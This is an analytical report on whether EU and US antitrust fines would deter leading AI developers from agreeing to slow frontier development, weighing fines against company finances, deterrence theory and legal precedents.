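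Anthropic has begun buying the chips for some of the data centres that other companies operate for it, Tully reported, and chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic's capital expenditure will therefore rise even if the amount of computing it uses stays the same.

Commitments also run over many years, so a one-off fine is better compared with one year's spending than with the total. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion over up to two decades. A fine of $4.7 billion is about 0.5% of that total, but if Anthropic paid in equal parts over twenty years, the fine would be about 10% of one year's payment. The actual payments will not be equal, so the percentage would vary from year to year.

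Some commitments are also harder to cancel than others. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven main computing contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

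The cloud companies' budgets, by contrast, overstate what the companies spend on their own AI development, because they cover much else. Google Cloud, which rents computing to outside customers, took in $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Amazon's capital expenditure pays for warehouses as well as data centres. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion, partly from leasing computing to others (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

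Adding the companies' figures together would count some data centres twice. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the cost appears in Alphabet's capital expenditure and the rent appears in Anthropic's commitments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion in long-term commitments of its own, extending past 2031.

### The fines as days of spending

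The comparison uses two of the record fines, the Android fine and Daimler's €1.01 billion fine in the trucks case. The trucks case is the closer precedent for a slowdown agreement. Converted at the same exchange rate, the Android fine was $4.7 billion and Daimler's was about $1.15 billion.

Dividing a fine by a company's annual spending and multiplying by 365 gives the number of days the company takes to spend that amount. For Alphabet, $4.7 billion is about 2.4% of $200 billion, or 8.6 days of spending. The table uses the midpoint when a company has given a range for its spending. The only figure for SpaceX is its annual rate of spending in the second half of the year.

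| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Android fine | In days | Daimler's fine | In days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2.1% | 7.8 | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 2.4% | 8.6 | 0.6% | 2.1 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 2.8% | 10.1 | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Meta | $140 billion | 3.4% | 12.3 | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| SpaceX | $114 billion (annual rate) | 4.1% | 15.0 | 1.0% | 3.7 |

The record fines are small beside these five companies' budgets. The largest cartel fine equals two to four days of each company's capital expenditure. Citicorp's $925 million fine, the American record, is smaller still.

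The same calculation is misleading for Anthropic because capital expenditure excludes the computing it rents. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital expenditure is less than $1 billion a year, so the Android fine would equal almost five years of it. Total operating expenses, which include the rented computing, are a better measure. They were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $70 billion a year. At that rate, the Android fine equals 24 days of spending and Daimler's fine equals six. Daimler's fine is also slightly less than Anthropic's monthly rent to SpaceX.

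### Other yardsticks

Capital expenditure shows how much a company is willing to invest, but companies don't pay fines out of it. The next table compares the fines with turnover, profit and cash. The turnover, operating profit and operating expenses are third-quarter figures multiplied by four. Alphabet's free cash flow covers the latest twelve months, and Anthropic's is double its figure for the first half of 2026.

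| Yardstick | Amount | Android fine | Daimler's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, turnover | $510 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Alphabet, capital expenditure | $200 billion | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Alphabet, operating profit | $162 billion | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, free cash flow | $19.7 billion | 24% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic, cash and short-term investments before the share sale | $122 billion | 3.9% | 0.9% |
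| Anthropic, operating expenses | $70 billion | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Anthropic, turnover | $68 billion | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, free cash flow | $6.9 billion | 68% | 17% |

The Android fine is under 1% of Alphabet's sales but about a quarter of its free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus capital expenditure. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. Alphabet would have had to pay a fine that quarter from savings, borrowing or new shares.

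Free cash flow is a slightly misleading measure of how much a fine hurts a company that is investing heavily. The Android fine is a high percentage of Alphabet's free cash flow more because Alphabet has chosen to build so much than because its business is weak. Alphabet could pay the fine by putting off nine days of construction, which would inconvenience Google's engineers but not cause a crisis.

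Anthropic could absorb a fine of this size less easily. Its operating profit in the second quarter, its highest so far, was about a fifth of the Android fine. The fine would also have exceeded its free cash flow for the first half of the year, which was about $3.45 billion. But the fine is small compared with the cash Anthropic holds.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of its ability to pay a fine. Most of the loss came from how it accounts for convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it did not pay out that money.

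The relative size of the fine therefore ranges from less than 1% to about two thirds, depending on the company and what the fine is compared with. None of these fines would come close to threatening a company's survival, but $4.7 billion would matter much more to Anthropic than to Alphabet.

### The legal maximum for each company

The European Union limits antitrust fines to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the business year before the decision, so the maximum fine differs enormously between companies. Record fines are therefore a poor guide to the most a developer could pay.

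| Company | Turnover | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, on 2025 sales | About $403 billion | $40 billion |
| Alphabet, at the third-quarter 2026 rate | $510 billion | $51 billion |
| OpenAI, on 2025 sales | About $13 billion | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI, at the rate of March 2026 | $24 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Anthropic, on 2025 sales | $4–7 billion | $0.4–0.7 billion |
| Anthropic, on 2026 sales | At least $50 billion | At least $5 billion |

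Both Anthropic figures are estimates. The company's sales were $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and its fourth-quarter sales were presumably between the third quarter's $1.4 billion and the $4.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026. For 2026, the table assumes that fourth-quarter sales will equal third-quarter sales and adds them to the $33.2 billion from the first three quarters, so the true figure should be higher if sales keep growing.

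Alphabet's maximum fine would be $51 billion, more than ten times the Android fine. That equals 93 days of capital expenditure, nearly four months of operating profit, or about two and a half years of free cash flow at the latest rate. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum, though, because most of Alphabet's sales are of advertising, which a slowdown agreement would hardly affect.

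The Commission can fine a company at most a tenth of its previous year's sales. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, that limit was far below the $4.7 billion Android fine, so the Commission could not lawfully have fined either of them that much. Comparing $4.7 billion with OpenAI's computing plans for this year therefore overstates the fine OpenAI could have faced.

The maximum fine is 10% of a company's yearly turnover, regardless of how much it spends. If *R* is yearly turnover and *B* is yearly spending, the maximum fine equals 36.5 × *R*/*B* days of spending. A company that spends as much as it takes in can therefore be fined up to about five weeks of spending. Alphabet's turnover is more than twice its capital expenditure, so its maximum is 93 days. SpaceX's turnover is only about half its capital expenditure, so its maximum of about $5.8 billion equals 19 days. The limit gives the most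 protection to a developer that spends investors' money long before it has many customers.

That protection disappears as sales grow. If Anthropic had been fined in 2026, it would have paid at most a few hundred million dollars, but in 2027 the maximum will be at least $5 billion. An investigation that began now and took the average of 948 days would end in mid-2029, so the Commission would use turnover from 2028. The maximum would still be $5 billion if Anthropic's sales stayed at $50 billion, and about $20 billion if they doubled in both 2027 and 2028. Doubling every year is far from certain, since Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but it would require a much lower quarterly rate than 47%.

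Fast growth also makes the limit less likely to reduce a fine. If a company grows for several years between the end of the infringement and the decision, the limit rises while the sales used to calculate the fine stay fixed. A young company would then pay closer to the full calculated amount.

An investor's turnover would not normally count toward the maximum fine. Google owns shares in Anthropic and Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, but the Commission adds an investor's turnover only if it holds that investor liable, which requires decisive influence over the company. Proving that Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI would raise OpenAI's maximum fine from a few billion dollars to tens of billions, so both sides would have reason to contest the question.

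The turnover limit also does not protect companies in the United States, where the maximum fine does not depend on a company's total sales.

### Whether tighter financing makes a fine harder to pay

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's market value dropped by nearly $500 billion after it published its third-quarter results, according to the Ukrainian article *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The drop was about a hundred times the Android fine. Investors had become more critical of AI spending by the large technology companies, which were relying more on debt and share sales to pay for it.

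Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and bought back no stock. Raising another $4.7 billion to pay a fine would have increased the total it raised from investors by about 11%. A company with $40.6 billion of quarterly operating profit could probably raise that much more even in a poor market.

SpaceX depends more on outside money. The $85.7 billion it raised in its June share sale would cover only about seven months of capital expenditure at the rate it plans for the fourth quarter. Its third-quarter net income of $4.4 billion was slightly less than the Android fine. If lenders and shareholders became reluctant to fund it in 2027, SpaceX would have to cut its building plans by tens of billions of dollars, and by somewhat more if it were also fined.

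Anthropic's share sale is the best recent test of whether a developer can still raise money, and the result was fairly reassuring for the company. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The valuation of about $1.5 trillion was lower than the $1.8–2.0 trillion that Tully had described as anticipated in October, so investors had become choosier about price.

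At that valuation, Anthropic could cover a fine of $4.7 billion by issuing new shares worth about 0.3% of the company. If its share price halved, it would need to issue about 0.6%. Either would dilute existing shareholders much less than the November sale did.

A fine would hurt more if AI developers could no longer sell shares or borrow. Anthropic could not cut its non-cancellable contracts, so it would have to save elsewhere, perhaps on short-term computing, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Giving up three months of that computing would save roughly enough to pay a fine the size of the Android one, but Anthropic would have less capacity to serve customers and train models. OpenAI may have even less room in its budget, since it has not yet sold shares to the public and some of the money it announced in March was to arrive later.

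The delay before payment helps all of them. The Commission usually gives a company three months to pay, and a company that appeals can provide a bank guarantee instead of cash until the courts have decided. Google's Android fine became final eight years after the Commission imposed it. Developers that agreed to slow down in 2026 would probably not have to pay before 2029, so market conditions then would matter more to them than the drop in the markets this autumn. A developer that expects to be short of cash by then has more reason to worry about a fine than its current bank balance suggests.

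## Weighing the fine against what a firm gains from slowing down

A developer that can afford a fine may still have no good reason to risk one. Whether it does depends on how much it expects to gain from a slowdown agreement, which no company reports in its accounts.

### The deterrence condition

Economists treat breaking the law as a gamble. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

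For a company considering a slowdown agreement, the condition needs three quantities. *G* is the private gain, meaning what the company itself gains by joining instead of continuing to compete. *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, and the fine deters the company if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

For example, a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine is an expected penalty of $200 million. A company would join the agreement if it expected to gain $300 million, but not if it expected to gain $100 million. Damages, prison and court orders would add to the expected penalty, but this calculation covers only the fine.

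The condition treats a 10% chance of losing $2 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $200 million. That is roughly right for shareholders who own shares in many companies. It is less accurate for executives, who could lose their jobs over a single bad ruling. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity. In this simple version, the two matter equally because doubling either doubles the expected penalty.

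In *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* (1983), Landes applied Becker's theory to cartels and asked how large a fine should be. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100. It also cuts output, so customers lose another $50 in benefits from purchases they no longer make. A $50 fine would be too low, because the members would not give up $100 of profit to avoid it. A $10,000 fine would deter them, but it would also deter a cartel that did more good than harm, such as one that saved $51 in production costs while causing the same $50 loss.

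Landes's answer was to set the fine equal to the net harm to everyone except the offenders, which is $150 in this example. If the authorities punish only some offenders, they have to divide the harm by the chance of punishment:

*F* = *H* / *p*,

where *H* is the net harm. With $10 of enforcement costs and a one-in-three chance of conviction, the fine would be $160 divided by one third, or $480.

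The optimal fine for society therefore depends on the harm to others, whereas the fine that would deter a particular company depends on that company's own gain. The authorities do not need to know the offender's profit to set the optimal fine, as Landes pointed out, nor do they need to know its budget.

Landes's theory also covers cartels that don't raise prices. If a cartel cuts output but rations its product at the old price, customers still lose $50, and he would still fine the cartel that amount. The same reasoning would apply to a slowdown agreement that left subscription prices unchanged.

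Landes used the word "net" because he subtracted any benefits to third parties. If a slowdown reduced the expected harm from a disaster by more than it harmed customers, the net harm would be negative and the optimal fine would be zero. But the agreement itself has to produce the benefit. Landes imagined early car makers setting up a joint sales agency, and argued that they could not defend it by pointing to the advantages of the car, which would have existed anyway. ASCAP, an American association of composers and music publishers, had a better defence. It offered a single licence for all its members' songs, which saved users the cost of negotiating for each song and which only a joint arrangement could provide. AI developers would similarly have to show that slowing down together produced extra safety that they could not have achieved separately.

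Another of Landes's examples involves several companies that pump oil from the same underground pool. Each ignores the costs that its pumping imposes on the others, so competition leads them to pump too much, and an agreement to pump less can be efficient. People who want AI developers to slow down see the race in much the same way, since each developer's haste adds to a danger that all of them face. Landes added that the oil companies, if they faced no penalty, might cut output further than efficiency required. AI developers with complete immunity might likewise slow down for longer than safety required, if doing so was profitable.

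### How often authorities catch hidden cartels

Most research on *p* concerns secret price-fixing. Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated in *Price Fixing* that the chance of American authorities indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. They based this on how long known cartels had lasted, since mostly short-lived cartels would suggest that the authorities usually caught them quickly. Later researchers used the same approach and found about 13% a year for cartels convicted by the European Commission and 24% for cartels in developing countries.

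These figures are an upper limit on the yearly chance of getting caught, though many people have since quoted them as the chance itself. Harrington and Wei showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017) that this is a mistake, which Harrington had made himself. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out, and we can estimate only the combined chance of the two from data on how long cartels last. If 15% of cartels end each year, the authorities might be catching nearly all of those or hardly any. The figures also can't be used to estimate how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both.

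Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, estimated that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of all cartels. He used a more elaborate version of a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a researcher marks 100 fish, returns them to a lake and then finds marks on 20 of the next 100 caught, the lake probably holds about 500. In Ormosi's version, companies that the European Commission had caught in more than one cartel took the place of the marked fish. His estimate too is probably an upper limit, because companies that are good at hiding never enter the data.

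Antitrust law seems to deter many companies from joining cartels even though they would probably not be caught. Using cautious assumptions, Davies and Ormosi estimated by simulation that authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do, and that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes.

### Why a public agreement is different

Nobody has to discover an agreement that chief executives announce themselves. The subscribers in the Buist case could find the events they cite on the internet, and they sued six days after Amodei's September essay. Their complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to the day the essay appeared, when the other leaders replied to it in public. Huamani reported that the complaint traces the beginnings to the employees' statement in July.

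*p* depends on the chance that the authorities learn of an agreement and the chance that they then punish it. A secret cartel is unlikely to be discovered, but it is often punished if it is, since few companies can explain away notes of a meeting to fix prices. The authorities will certainly know about a public slowdown agreement, but they are less likely to punish it, because they may decide not to act or may lose in court.

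Suppose the authorities have a 15% chance of finding a secret cartel and a 90% chance of punishing it once found. Then *p* is 13.5%. If they are certain to know about a public slowdown agreement and have a 30% chance of punishing it, *p* is 30%, more than twice as high. But *p* for the slowdown could also be much lower than 13.5% if the authorities were sympathetic to the developers' reasons. So the detection rates for hidden cartels are little help in estimating *p* for a public slowdown.

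They would become relevant again if the developers hid part of the arrangement. For example, four companies might announce a common safety standard and privately agree on release dates. The public part would draw attention to the private part, so detection would probably be more likely than for an ordinary cartel, but not certain.

### Why capital expenditure is the wrong yardstick

Under the deterrence condition, a fine deters a company if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from the agreement, whatever the company's budget. Capital expenditure shows roughly how large a fine a company could pay, but not how much it would gain by risking one. If two companies each expect to gain $1 billion from an agreement and face an expected penalty of $1.5 billion, they have the same reason to stay out, even if one has a budget of $150 billion and the other a budget of $10 billion.

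Losing a billion dollars costs shareholders a billion dollars whether the company is large or small, so even a rich company has reason to avoid a relatively small fine. Similarly, a developer that spends $150 billion a year still negotiates the price of chips. The idea that a rich company would ignore such a fine probably comes from thinking about people. A millionaire may not care about a $100 parking ticket, because $100 makes almost no difference to their life.

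A fine deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. If a company with $1 billion faces a $5 billion fine, it can lose at most $1 billion, and the other $4 billion does not deter it. The largest developers have or can raise enough cash to pay a record fine in full, so their wealth makes a fine more effective in this respect.

A large budget suggests that a company has a lot at stake in a slowdown, but it does not show whether the company would gain or lose from one.

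### What goes into the private gain

The most obvious gain from slowing down is lower spending. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) described the race to train larger models as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by spending more, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off spending less. It discussed a slowdown forced by local opposition to data centres, but an agreement could have the same financial effect. It cited the research firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If that estimate is right, a company could probably reduce its losses by building less.

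MacCarthy and Klaus also thought that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Their evidence was that spending on Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, had levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. That is weak evidence about models nobody has built yet, and developers are spending so much because they expect better models to do work that current ones can't.

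A slowdown would also save much less if it only postponed spending. Delaying $15 billion of construction by a year, rather than cancelling it, would save about $1.1 billion if the company's cost of capital is 8% a year, plus whatever it gains from cheaper or better chips.

A coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on developers, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, but no public evidence establishes that this pressure motivated their calls to slow down in September.

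Developers would also gain from softer competition. If no rival is about to release a better model, a company has less need to cut prices or offer generous free versions to keep its customers. The leading company may benefit most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, but granted that the concern might be genuine. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, was harsher, calling the slowing of the frontier a "moat", a business term for a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

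How much the leader benefits would depend on the terms of the agreement. If all the developers agreed to improve their models at the same slower rate, the leader would stay ahead for longer. If they agreed on a maximum level of capability, the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. A developer that is behind might therefore benefit from a limit on capability but lose from an agreement to improve at the same slower rate.

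A slowdown might also reduce the company's own risks. In a passage of his September essay that Trent quoted, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The company whose model did this would face lawsuits and lose customers, and governments might ban its products. Its rivals would probably suffer too, because new restrictions would apply to everyone.

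Developers may also want to avoid restrictions they had no part in designing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not set. If so, a developer could gain from a slowdown agreement even if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

However, a slowdown could leave AI developers paying for computing they no longer need, because many of their contracts require payment whether or not they use the capacity. MacCarthy and Klaus proposed shifting this capacity from training models to running them for customers, which brings in the revenue. They conceded that this might not work as a business strategy, because business customers were becoming more careful about their employees' use of AI and switching to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can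 download and run. Goldman Sachs, for example, had stopped employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools. If demand is weak, some of the chips will sit idle and lose value.

Debt can make a slowdown more or less attractive. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, a newsletter post about data-centre financing, that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. A developer that planned to borrow for its next data centre might welcome a reason to delay it, especially if its rivals had to delay theirs. A developer that has already borrowed has to pay interest on schedule, and may need the revenue from better models to do so.

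Finally, the members of an agreement would lose ground to companies outside it. Landes gave the example of a cartel with competitors that had not joined. Customers paid $100 more, of which $75 went to the cartel and $25 to the outsiders, who also charged the higher price. His example assumed that the outsiders could not expand. If they could have, they would have taken customers from the cartel, and the cartel could not have kept prices up.

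For American AI developers, the most important outsiders are Chinese. Berkowitz quoted Amodei's view that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If an agreement lasted longer than the lead, its members would lose customers, and it would also create the security risk that Amodei had in mind.

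The gain also has to come from the agreement, so only the additional benefit of having rivals slow down counts. The benefits of the voluntary steps that Amodei listed in November do not count, because Anthropic can keep them whether or not anyone else agrees to slow down.

### Three cases with the same budget and the same fine

Suppose a developer with an annual budget of $150 billion considers joining a one-year slowdown agreement. It faces a 30% chance of a $5 billion fine, so the expected penalty is $1.5 billion, or 1% of its budget. The table shows how its private gain might add up in three situations. All figures are invented.

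| $ billion | Slowdown for public safety | Company fears catastrophe | Strong outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending saved | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Softer competition | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Less risk to the company | 3 | 42 | 3 |
| Idle capacity and interest | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Revenue delayed or lost to outsiders | −10 | −10 | −21 |
| **Private gain** | **1** | **40** | **−10** |
| Expected penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
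| Gain minus expected penalty | −0.5 | 38.5 | −11.5 |
| Does the company join? | No | Yes | No, even without a fine |

The fine is equally small relative to the budget in all three columns, but it changes the company's decision only when the slowdown is for public safety. Comparing a fine with the budget therefore can't show whether the fine will deter the company.

If a company's main reason for slowing down is public safety, its private gain may well be small, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a slowdown prevents $200 billion of expected damage, of which the company would have borne only $3 billion. If idle data centres and delayed revenue cost it $2 billion, its net gain is $1 billion. A $5 billion fine would then be enough to stop an agreement worth far more than that to the public. By Landes's rule, the optimal fine would be zero, provided that customers lost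 less than the public gained.

The fine would be less effective against a cartel that used safety as a pretext. If the developers mainly wanted to stop competing, and softer competition was worth $14 billion to the company instead of $4 billion, its private gain would be $11 billion and it would join. The same fine could therefore deter developers that wanted to serve the public but not those that wanted higher profits.

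The decision in the public-safety case also depends on the chance of punishment. The fine deters the company only if that chance is above 20%, since 20% of $5 billion is $1 billion. At 15%, the company would join. Delaying the fine matters less. If the company would not pay for three years and discounts future costs at 8% a year, the expected penalty falls to about $1.2 billion, which would still deter it.

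A company that fears catastrophe is much harder to deter, because its survival is at stake. A company worth $1.5 trillion, close to Anthropic's valuation in November, would gain the $42 billion in the table by reducing the chance of its own destruction by 2.8 percentage points. With a 30% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $133 billion to outweigh a private gain of $40 billion. That is more than two and a half times the legal maximum Alphabet would face in Europe at its current rate of sales.

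This result depends on the company's beliefs, which may be wrong. A chief executive who overestimated the danger would be as hard to deter as one who judged it correctly. The company would also have to believe that the agreement would reduce the risk. If it expected a developer outside the agreement to cause the same disaster a few months later, the $42 billion would shrink.

Becker's theory is about utility, not just money, so it also allows for executives who value safety for its own sake. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Berkowitz reported that Altman had ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, partly because the company had too much safety work to do. If such statements are sincere, these leaders would accept a slowdown that cost their shareholders some money, and deterring them would take a larger fine than one calculated from the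 financial figures alone. The fine itself would not deter an executive who was willing to lose $10 billion for safety and expected to lose only $2 billion, including the fine.

If developers outside the agreement are strong competitors, the fine does not affect the company's decision. The company would lose $10 billion by slowing down, so it would refuse even if a waiver from competition law made the agreement legal. If it blamed competition law for its refusal, it would not be giving the real reason.

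A larger budget could make the company more or less willing to join. If the budget and everything else in the table except the penalty doubled, the company's private gain in the public-safety case would be $2 billion, and it would join. In the case with strong outsiders, it would lose $20 billion and have even more reason to refuse. The result also depends on how much of the budget the company can cancel. If it had already signed contracts for half of the $12 billion it hoped to save, its $1 billion gain in the public-safety case would become a $5 billion loss.

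### When every developer has to join

A single company's decision is not enough, because Anthropic made its own willingness to pause conditional on other developers doing the same. Suppose an agreement needs four developers and each is willing to join with a probability of 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four join is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

So an agreement that each company would probably accept is more likely than not to fail. With five companies, the chance falls to 33%.

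When a slowdown needs all four developers to agree, a fine reduces the chance of an agreement by more than it reduces any one developer's willingness to join. If a fine lowers each developer's chance of agreeing from 90% to 80%, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree falls from 66% to 41%. The most reluctant developer also decides the outcome. Three companies might fear a catastrophe and be ready to risk almost any fine, but if the fourth expects to gain only $1 billion from slowing down, a $5 billion fine could stop all of them.

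The other three could try to pay the fourth to join. In the invented example, the fourth would need only a little over $0.5 billion, which is small compared with the $38.5 billion each of the others expects to gain after subtracting the expected penalty. But paying a competitor to hold back its product would look even more like a cartel and would probably raise the chance of punishment for everyone.

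Requiring all four firms to join halves the chance of an agreement, which would be 82% if any three were enough. If only three joined, though, they would have a strong competitor outside the agreement, which would reduce what each of them gained and perhaps make some of them change their minds.

The events of 12 September are good evidence against the assumption of independence. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman did so at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Four companies that had decided separately would be unlikely to announce their decisions within nine hours of each other, and the last three were all responding to the first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had described the same dependence in July. A company that won't slow down alone may be willing to do so once its rivals have committed.

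If the developers' decisions are linked in this way, the chance of an agreement is higher than 41%. If the first developer has an 80% chance of joining, and each of the others has a 95% chance once those before it have joined, the chance that all four join is 69%. If they always made the same decision, it would be 80%.

A developer might instead become less willing to join as more of its rivals do, because it does best if they slow down and it does not. If the fourth company had only a 50% chance of joining once the other three had, the chance of an agreement would be 26%. It could fall as low as 20% even if each company were still willing 80% of the time overall. The temptation to stay out is weaker when the agreement takes effect only if all four sign, because a company that refuses then has no slowdown to exploit. It would have more to gain by signing and then cheating, which is why the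 developers have emphasized verification so much.

If each company has an 80% chance of being willing to sign, the chance that all of them are willing could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The 41% figure assumes that they decide independently. The evidence from September points to the upper half of the range, though endorsing an essay is a much smaller commitment than signing an agreement. Berkowitz noted that the leaders had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

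A ruling for the plaintiffs in the Buist case would probably make all four developers less willing to agree to slow down. They face the same threat of a fine, and their lawyers read the same statutes and are following the same lawsuit.

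## How likely a slowdown agreement is to be punished

Developers that agree to slow down will pay a fine only if an authority brings a case and wins it. Authorities rarely bring cases they expect to lose, so the strength of the legal argument affects both steps.

### The case that a joint pause is illegal

If four rival developers agree to release nothing new for six months, their customers get less than competition would have given them, so a court could treat the pause as a limit on output and apply the per se rule. Delaying a better product hurts customers much as a shortage of an existing one does, so the developers would have a weak defense if they argued that they had withdrawn nothing from sale.

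A better argument for the developers is that their agreement is a new kind. Courts may decline to apply the per se rule to a type of agreement they have little experience with, as Felstead noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Judges have seen many competitors agree to limit output, but hardly any agree to stop work because a test showed their product was dangerous.

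An American antitrust fine requires a criminal case, which only the Justice Department can bring. In practice, the department prosecutes only agreements it considers illegal per se, so the choice of legal test largely decides whether a fine is possible. It also advises staff in its antitrust manual that a criminal investigation may be inappropriate where the law is unsettled or the issues are truly novel, and both are true of a slowdown agreement.

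### Why safety is a weak defence

The US National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethical rule that forbade members to compete on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before they could discuss the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that hiring the lowest bidder would lead to careless work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

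In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court refused to weigh the danger that competition might pose to public safety. It held that Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, so defendants cannot win by arguing that it is harmful in their own industry. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the act, and added that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act.

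The developers' main reason for slowing down is that competition pushes them to release dangerous products too early. The engineers made a very similar argument and lost. Felstead thought a court might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The second reason is doubtful, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer.

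The developers could make a stronger argument about the scope of the restriction. The engineers' ban covered every client and every project, however simple. A pause would restrict competition much less if it applied only to models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities and ended once the developer had fixed the problem.

Lower courts have occasionally been more receptive to social aims. MIT and the Ivy League universities used to agree on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. A trial judge ruled the arrangement illegal, but in United States v. Brown University (1993) an appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not properly considered whether the arrangement helped poorer students attend. AI developers could cite the decision, though a judge might not extend it from non-profit universities to companies worth a trillion dollars.

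### Two precedents from the car industry

The two closest precedents concern agreements about how fast to introduce a technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to delay fitting one device nationwide until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it to the 1962 models. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, but they fitted the controls to the 1966 models after the state approved devices from outside suppliers.

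A grand jury had investigated the carmakers, but the department chose a civil suit, and the companies settled within the year. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. They promised to make no agreement to hold back pollution controls, and to license their existing patents on those controls without royalties.

The European case is the 2021 decision on diesel exhaust. The cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and a larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly, and between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated tank sizes and how far a car could travel on one filling. Each therefore knew that its rivals would not compete by offering cleaner cars. The European Commission did not accuse the companies of breaking the emission limits.

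AI developers that agreed on release dates would be doing what the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of doing, and a common limit on capability would resemble the German companies' agreement on AdBlue tanks. The Commission told those companies that some parts of their cooperation raised no concern, including a standard AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. This suggests that, in Europe, AI developers would run much less risk by sharing testing tools than by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

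A slowdown agreement would have almost the opposite purpose to that of the carmakers, who saved money by holding back equipment that protected the public. AI developers would be holding back products that they believed might endanger people. The precedents are also weaker than they look because both cases were settled without a court ruling on either theory.

American authorities have since investigated vehicle manufacturers for agreeing to do more for the public than federal law required. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to limit greenhouse gas emissions more strictly than the first Trump administration was planning to require. The Justice Department investigated them for possible antitrust violations but closed the case a few months later without acting. The FTC's 2025 investigation of the Clean Truck Partnership ended similarly, except that the manufacturers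 had to make promises. So a good purpose may not prevent an investigation, but neither of these led to a fine.

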